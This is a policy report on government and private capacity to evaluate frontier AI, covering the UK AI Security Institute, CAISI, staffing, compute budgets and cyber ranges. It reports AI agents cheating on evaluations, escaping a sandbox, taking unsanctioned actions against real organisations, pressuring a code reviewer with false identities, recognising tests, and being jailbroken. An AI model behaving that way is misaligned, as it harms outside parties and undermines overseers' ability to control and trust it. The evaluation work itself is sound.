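# Government capacity to evaluate frontier AI and the role of private evaluators

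## What frontier AI evaluation is and who does it

Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable AI models for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or evading the people responsible for them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models. Since late 2023, several governments have also tested frontier models, through bodies including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. A small group of private organisations does similar work, some of it alongside those governments.

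A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write prose, answer scientific questions and work on computer code, whereas an older kind of system did one job, such as reading X-rays. The frontier moves within months, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated, and the US government has tried to avoid this problem by defining the frontier with a test. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies are to develop a secret benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score), which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models. A developer can ask in advance whether a model it is still building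 is likely to qualify, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its public release, when the developer can still strengthen its protections or hold it back. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall it. The June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

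### From task to finding

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. AISI's biology quiz is one of the simplest examples. AISI built a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique, the output of computational tools and general biology. It kept the questions private because a model that had seen them in training could recite the answers. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The models then answered the same questions, usually ten times each to reduce the effect of chance, and the researchers compared their scores with this baseline.

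The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models scored about 40% below the expert baseline in 2022 and first passed it in early 2024. By 2025, the best models exceeded it by up to 60%. Raw scores rose from roughly 23% to roughly 61%.

So the best models now outperform specialists on these questions. AISI uses other tests to assess whether the models' knowledge would help anyone in a laboratory. In one of them, models write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and a second AI system grades it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component, so the experiment could not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory trials of selected protocols supported the grades.

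AISI also ran a study in which people with no scientific background tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are easy to misread as probabilities, so as an illustration, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would mean about 54% in the group with AI. The study comes much closer than the quiz to showing officials whether someone can now do a dangerous thing they could not do before, but it takes far more time and more specialised people.

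Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing time, and it can change the result a great deal. Much of it is building a scaffold, software that lets the model use other programs and break a job into parts. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over that of the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. Historically, a new model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent.

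Computing time has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises joint research with the company Irregular, which found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber security. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how long it can work on a problem. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising such limits even changed how fast the frontier appeared to move. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. The reliability of a report that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore depends on how hard evaluators tried to find that ability.

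### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The biology quiz tests capability, which is whether the model can do a task when asked. Propensity tests measure whether the model does it unprompted, and safeguard tests measure whether anyone can stop the model from doing it.

A model can be capable of a behaviour without showing any propensity for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", when prompted to. But in models released up to October 2025, AISI saw no evidence of either behaviour arising spontaneously.

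Later evidence on other kinds of misbehaviour is less comforting. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. During a routine cyber test, AI agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

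Cheating also distorts capability results, since an agent that finds a shortcut to the answer gets a score that overstates its ability. Propensity is hard to test because the evaluator has to build a situation in which the model could misbehave without suggesting that it should, and a model that recognises the test may act differently. In April 2026 AISI described how an AI agent running inside a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

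Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer places on a model to prevent misuse. Specialists test them by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should block, and recording how much work it takes to find one. For certain categories of malicious request, the UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Because the institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, an estimate of the effort an attack takes is more useful than a pass or fail result.

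Safeguards also interfere with capability tests. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. This is one reason evaluators care so much about which version of a model a developer lets them use.

### The public bodies

The British government launched the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). AISI has no legal power over developers, but it does have influence. The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that AISI is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions and will not designate any system as "safe". According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI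 tests leading systems before and after deployment, and its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards and make deployment decisions.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it, and it was operating by April 2024, when it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly. Later that year the two bodies jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. CAISI cannot compel anyone to take part. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified evaluations that focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

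The EU AI Office has a different legal status. The European Commission set it up within its own services by a decision of 24 January 2024 to oversee the AI Act, which entered into force that August. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the office is the sole authority supervising providers of general-purpose models across the Union. It can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

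The British and American bodies have both changed their names. AISI was the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said its work would not change. But the 2023 policy paper had listed biased outputs among its evaluation priorities, so the institute's stated remit did narrow.

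The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary in the second Trump administration, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By 12 October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The new name matches the wording of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This report uses CAISI from here on, the name on the body's assessments from earlier in 2026.

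### The private evaluators

A private evaluator is a company or non-profit, separate from the developer and from government, that tests frontier models or inspects a developer's safety practices. These organisations came to evaluation from different fields.

Some private evaluators are non-profit research groups. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. AISI adopted the method for its own cyber tests. AISI has also paid Epoch AI, another research organisation, to ask AI researchers how they expect their own field to be automated. Security companies such as Irregular use their experience of attacking and defending computer systems to test a model's hacking ability and to break its safeguards.

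Fewer evaluators specialise in biosecurity. One is SecureBio, a non-profit that builds tests of practical virology. Writing a good question about a dangerous pathogen requires knowing which steps are hard, and the question itself may need to be kept secret, which is why AISI withholds the details of its own high-risk tasks. Data companies, of which Scale AI is the best known, also test models. They supply developers with training material written and graded by people, and the same paid experts can write and mark test questions. Their customers may therefore include the companies whose models they test.

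### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In 2023, the British government observed that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced AI systems. Most evaluations took place inside the leading AI companies, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. The government also found that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. A developer knows how it trained a model and what its internal tests found, but it also sells the model, and a bad result can delay a launch or give a competitor an advantage. This conflict matters even if the company reports its results honestly, because it also decides how thoroughly to test.

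These arguments support having a tester independent of the developer, but they don't show that it must be a government body. A competent non-profit with good access might do. The policy paper gave public accountability and secrecy as two further reasons for government to do the testing. Evaluations that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, such as what stops people from building a particular weapon, and the paper held that only governments could run them. The secrecy argument covers only part of what the public bodies do, since the evaluations that CAISI leads are unclassified and the secret benchmark of 2026 went to the National Security Agency and its partners.

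Public testers have the advantage of being free from commercial pressure, but they too have their own interests and face other pressures. NIST lists defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments as one of CAISI's tasks. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings.

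Governments already share the work of evaluating frontier AI with allies, developers and private evaluators, and no government could do all of it alone. The open question is which parts a government must be able to do with its own staff and computers, and which it can get from others and still be able to tell whether the results are right.

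## What evaluation capacity consists of and what it costs

Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, tests, secure facilities, access and authority that let a body produce findings someone can act on. Authority here means the standing to run tests and report the results. It does not include the power to stop a company from releasing a model, which neither AISI nor CAISI has, so a body with plenty of capacity may still depend on others to act on its findings.

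Each part of evaluation capacity is of little use without the others. A government could buy a lot of computing time and learn almost nothing from it if its staff couldn't tell a real success from a fluke. Likewise, a well-built test doesn't help a minister who hears the result a month after the model's release.

### Staff and expertise

Most of the work in an evaluation goes into building the test and interpreting the result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described this work in a May 2026 estimate of what CAISI would need. Besides elicitation, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. A team too small to do this will still get scores but won't know which ones to believe.

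AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers. One AISI team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

People with these skills can usually earn more at a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. For the United States, IFP used a midpoint salary of $195,200 a year for technical staff, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It argued that CAISI would have to use special pay authorities to hire senior researchers and team leaders.

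Some tests also need specialists in the danger itself. Some of these specialists need secret knowledge, which the British government cited in 2023 as a reason to do its own testing. Without specialists, a team might raise an alarm over textbook information or overlook the one step that has stopped real attackers. The specialists can work in different agencies. IFP expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with agencies such as the Department of Energy, and AISI consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, on its harder hacking tests.

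### Test suites

A government needs tests that models have never seen. In October 2026, Scale AI published results from one it had built with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The test has 600 questions on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale has not published the questions, just as AISI does not publish its biology quiz. The roughly 30 frontier models tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially harmful.

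Even a secret test can become too easy. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it was testing models on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no route deliberately left open by its designers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (December 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

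Zero Energy therefore shows that the two newer models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show which of the two is stronger or how much better a future model is. An evaluator without a harder test ready can no longer measure differences among the most capable models, even if its staff and computers are excellent.

### Computing power

Each attempt a model makes at a task uses computing power, and longer attempts cost more. Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens a model may use. The best evidence on how much the cap matters comes from AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, and the study behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

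The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the software indicated whether an answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that it had received the answer. Models could submit answers repeatedly within an attempt. When an attempt exceeded a model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The token limit per attempt ranged from 5 million to 30 million.

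McFadyen and colleagues also used cyber results that AISI had already collected. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. These tasks are short hacking problems where the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Five models had tried The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens.

AISI reports some of the cyber results as an 80% time horizon, which is METR's task-length measure calculated at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

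| Test | Smaller token budget | Larger token budget | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks, current frontier | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| AISI cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 percentage points |
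| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (software engineering) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

The cyber results are the most worrying for a government. With the smaller token budget, AISI would have reported that the best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person two hours, rather than the 14 hours it found with the larger budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more, and none completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached the 50 million cap, so the higher figures probably understate their ability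 too.

The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. AISI had previously estimated, from tests at 2.5 million tokens, that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget while older ones tend to stall. A government that relied on the cheaper tests would have misjudged both where the frontier was and how long it had before the next advance.

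A fixed cap on tokens first hides what an agent can do on the most difficult tasks. AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. AISI puts an hour-long task at millions of tokens and a week of work at billions. That is a steeper rise than in AISI's own fitted trend, where tokens grow no faster than human time. On that trend, a 40-hour task would need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which might mean hundreds of millions. The difference matters a great deal for setting a budget, but AISI had not yet published the underlying analysis in July.

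Extra computing doesn't raise scores much on every benchmark. HealthBench scores barely moved, and the two software benchmarks gained little because evaluators already run them with large computing budgets. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. This would explain why it raises cyber security scores so much. It also means that we can't infer much from the cyber results about how far a small computing budget distorts a biology test.

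Some scores were also higher because a task counted as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. Letting a model retry until it succeeds is a reasonable way to measure hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but it is less reasonable for exam questions. The mathematics result is also uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

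In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) sensibly argues that a raw score is fine when extra spending doesn't change it, but that the metric must account for spending when more would still improve the score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower ones. It has also released a tool that it says stops testing once an estimate is precise enough and continues where uncertainty is high.

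### Secure test environments

A secure test environment lets a model act freely inside a test while keeping it from reaching anything outside. This is especially hard in cyber security, because real attackers have internet access and the evaluator wants to know what the model could do with the same tools. In 2026, several evaluators found that models under test had reached real systems.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The Indian Express reported that the models had reached the internet from third-party test environments, which Anthropic said were misconfigured, and that the company paused those evaluations. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an October 2026 commentary in SC Media, reported that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to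 contact had not noticed the activity.

OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test run with Irregular. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but it did. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular later said that all the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed came from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified the people affected.

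A mistake by one private evaluator caused incidents at more than one developer. A government that buys tests from the same company would be exposed to the same mistake, and its staff might have no way to detect it. SC Media's commentary recommends that buyers ask whether an evaluator can tell them, months later, which of their tests ran on a faulty configuration. The answer would help a government work out which past results it could still trust, but only if the evaluator had kept good records.

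AISI's own incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

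AISI identified several causes. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the task's limits when the instructions were correct. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

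Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, involved unsanctioned actions. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

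The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI only noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring the agents as they worked might have caught the problem days earlier, but nobody had set it up. The agents had not escaped from their test environment. In a separate case in July, OpenAI's models escaped from theirs through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

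The incident disrupted AISI's most sensitive work for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing only around the start of October. By then, with help from the NCSC, it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring of each evaluation, and changed how it designs tests. AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra during the pause, before the model's release in September. A smaller body without its own security team could have taken longer to notice the problem and recover from it.

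An evaluator that blocks all internet access protects the public but may miss attacks that depend on outside tools. Evaluators will need environments that allow only specific connections, and building these takes skilled engineers.

### From finding to decision

Evaluators have to get their findings to someone who can use them in time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

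According to IFP, the American response was slower and less organised. After the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency responsible for protecting the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP said briefings to policymakers were infrequent and usually too general, partly because the government had too few experts to give them. In August 2026, IFP recommended that CAISI be able to advise senior officials directly.

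Someone also has to explain the limits of the finding. When AISI reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, pointed out that this didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He then advised organisations to take steps such as fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Defenders could act on this advice even if nobody had the power to block the models.

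Other dangers require a decision by the developer. When AISI's staff find a way past a model's safeguards, they tell the company. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's red teams (groups that simulate attacks), says companies do try to fix the problems and report back. This cooperation has produced results, but AISI can't require it.

AISI also relies on the companies' goodwill for access to their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI had the same staff, computers and tests as before, but could not use them on those models. By October it was testing the latest models again (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

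No British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A gap in AISI's testing could therefore go unnoticed. The government has since announced plans for legislation on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses (*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Infosecurity Magazine). That would help with events like those of July, but reporting incidents does not give a public evaluator a right to test.

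A regulator with legal authority still needs evaluation capacity. The EU AI Office, for example, needs people who can run or check a test before it can justify using its powers.

### What an American evaluator would cost

IFP's detailed estimate of May 2026 gives costs for two versions of CAISI, which then had about $15 million for the year. A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry, foreign partners or the intelligence agencies. An equipped CAISI would cost $84 million and could carry out all the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it.

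IFP starts with staff costs. It multiplies the $195,200 salary by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's own budget, to get an all-in cost of about $350,000 per technical employee. It uses the same rate for everyone, which it admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. At this rate, the four workstreams cost $52 million. IFP then adds leadership and support staff, 10% for other overheads, and finally contracting and computing, at 10% and 8% of the resulting subtotal.

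IFP's total and percentages are enough to work out the other amounts. If the base is B, the total is B + 0.10B + 0.08B, or 1.18B. The total is $84 million, so the base is $71.2 million and the computing budget, 0.08B, is about $5.7 million. The staff numbers below assume that each workstream's budget goes entirely to salaries at the standard rate.

| Part of the estimate | Cost ($ million) | Approximate staff |
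|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and industry work | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff (derived) | 12.7 | 36 |
| Other overheads, 10% of staff costs (derived) | 6.5 | |
| Contracting, 10% of the base (derived) | 7.1 | |
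| Computing, 8% of the base (derived) | 5.7 | |
| Total | 84.0 | 184 |

IFP says it assumed between six and ten technical employees for each support employee, which would mean 15 to 25 support staff, but the remainder in the table implies 36. With IFP's ratios, the total would fall to between $74 million and $79 million, and computing to between $5.0 million and $5.3 million. IFP's published spreadsheet of individual costs should give the exact figure, but computing comes to between $5 million and $6 million either way. At the same percentages, a limited CAISI would have about $1.8 million for computing.

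Whether this is enough depends on how long the tests run. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, running AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 17.75 billion tokens and cost about $89,000 per model. An equipped CAISI could afford this more than 60 times a year. Even the limited version could therefore easily afford tests with the larger budgets in AISI's study.

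Longer tasks would cost much more. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. At 1 billion tokens each, the same 355 attempts would cost about $1.8 million per model, so CAISI would spend almost its whole annual budget testing three models on cyber security alone. Attempts that succeed early would cost less, prices may fall, and developers might provide some computing for free. Still, 8% looks adequate for the cyber tests of mid-2026 but too little for tasks that take a person weeks. A more basic problem is that IFP ties computing to the payroll, while the cost depends on the number of models, tasks and attempts, and on the length of each attempt.

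IFP may also be too optimistic about how long tests last. It expects that CAISI could build most of its evaluations early, use them for many years and then move staff to other work. AISI's experience with cyber ranges suggests otherwise. The best models were solving its hardest range every time only months after The Last Ones had been a serious test. At least in cyber security, building new tests is a permanent cost. Knowledge tests in slower-moving fields might last longer, although they can also become too easy.

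The estimate also doesn't include a separate amount for secure test environments. The existing workstreams, overheads or contracts would have to cover the engineers who build them and the staff who watch tests as they run. IFP published its figures in May, before the summer's incidents, and secure test environments would probably be a major expense in an estimate made today.

All of this suggests that $84 million is more likely to be too low than too high for the full list of tasks. That conclusion calls for some caution, because IFP wants CAISI to grow and based its figures partly on conversations with people at evaluation organisations. Its equipped CAISI would also have nearly twice as many staff as AISI had in May. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. This comparison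 is weaker, because neither the number of frontier models that need testing nor the cost of testing each one grows with the size of a government's budget.

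## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and smaller institutes built capacity

AISI is already about as large as the equipped CAISI that IFP costed at $84 million. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the May 2026 exchange rate. When AISI advertised for a new director in June 2026, it said it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. IFP's figures imply about 184 staff for the equipped CAISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gave AISI roughly 100 employees, which would make the equipped CAISI nearly twice its size, but that figure probably covers only technical staff.

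The match makes IFP's estimate look realistic for ordinary running costs. But AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which £66 million a year could not pay for. An American body would need similar access, or a larger budget, to do the same work.

### Building AISI

AISI began in the summer of 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The idea came out of a meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. AISI started with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

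In its first 11 weeks, the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. By February 2024, less than eight months after it started, it had begun pre-deployment testing, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI. In August 2025 it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The total for June 2026 is lower, but the technical team has kept growing, unless AISI counted contractors or secondees differently in the two years.

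The government gave AISI another £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At the current rate of spending, that would last between three and four years. In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money is spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

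Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same British Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. Another £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, not to test models, but it will depend heavily on two companies whose models AISI tests.

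#### Pay and recruitment

AISI pays its engineers a base salary plus a technical allowance. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer*. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The salary range for the director's post was £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior engineer can earn more than a new director.

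Many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. Some describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", which implies that they will eventually leave, so AISI probably has to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

Higher pay would not cost much relative to AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff earned £105,000 on average, the middle of the range, their salaries would total £10.5 million, about a sixth of what AISI spends. Doubling their salaries would cost another sixth. The doubled salaries wouldn't match the largest offers from developers, but these figures suggest that what the civil service will accept limits pay more than AISI's budget does.

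AISI may also be able to hire applicants of any nationality for its engineering jobs, which would give it a larger pool to choose from than most government bodies have. Its senior staff come from the companies it tests and from the intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

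Hiring from developers brings in people who know how the models work, but it also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Selling shares deals with the financial conflict, but staff may still have friends at a developer or want to return to one after a few years in government.

AISI has institutional links with the intelligence agencies as well as links through individual careers. The NCSC, which advises on AISI's cyber ranges, is part of GCHQ. Both are partners of AISI in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8.22 million of government money, as Sims reported in the trade magazine Security Matters.

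#### Computers and software

The £1.5 billion of computing is of limited use for testing models such as GPT-6 Astra, which normally run on computers that the developer controls, so AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test them. Public computers are more useful for AISI's own research and for open-weight models, which its engineers host themselves.

AISI's best-known software is Inspect, which it made freely available in April 2024. Inspect handles the parts that most evaluations have in common, so evaluators can spend their time on the task itself. It gives the model a task and tools, lets it write and run code inside a closed environment, manages multi-turn exchanges, and can have a second model grade the answer. AISI has since added a collection of ready-made tests, a sandboxing toolkit and tools for reading long transcripts. In June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, which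 it says opens up more of the software behind its evaluations.

Publishing the software lets outsiders check AISI's methods and saves other institutes from writing their own software, but it doesn't let outsiders reproduce the results of AISI's secret tests. AISI also shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so its published tests show only part of what the money has bought.

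### What AISI's tests found

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which runs from exploring the network to full takeover. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets evaluators track progress towards a full attack before any model completes one.

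AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the test carried no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

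Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so its failure is only weak evidence that it couldn't have attacked the equipment itself.

A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development). It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Chance could explain much of the rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones, because with only ten attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

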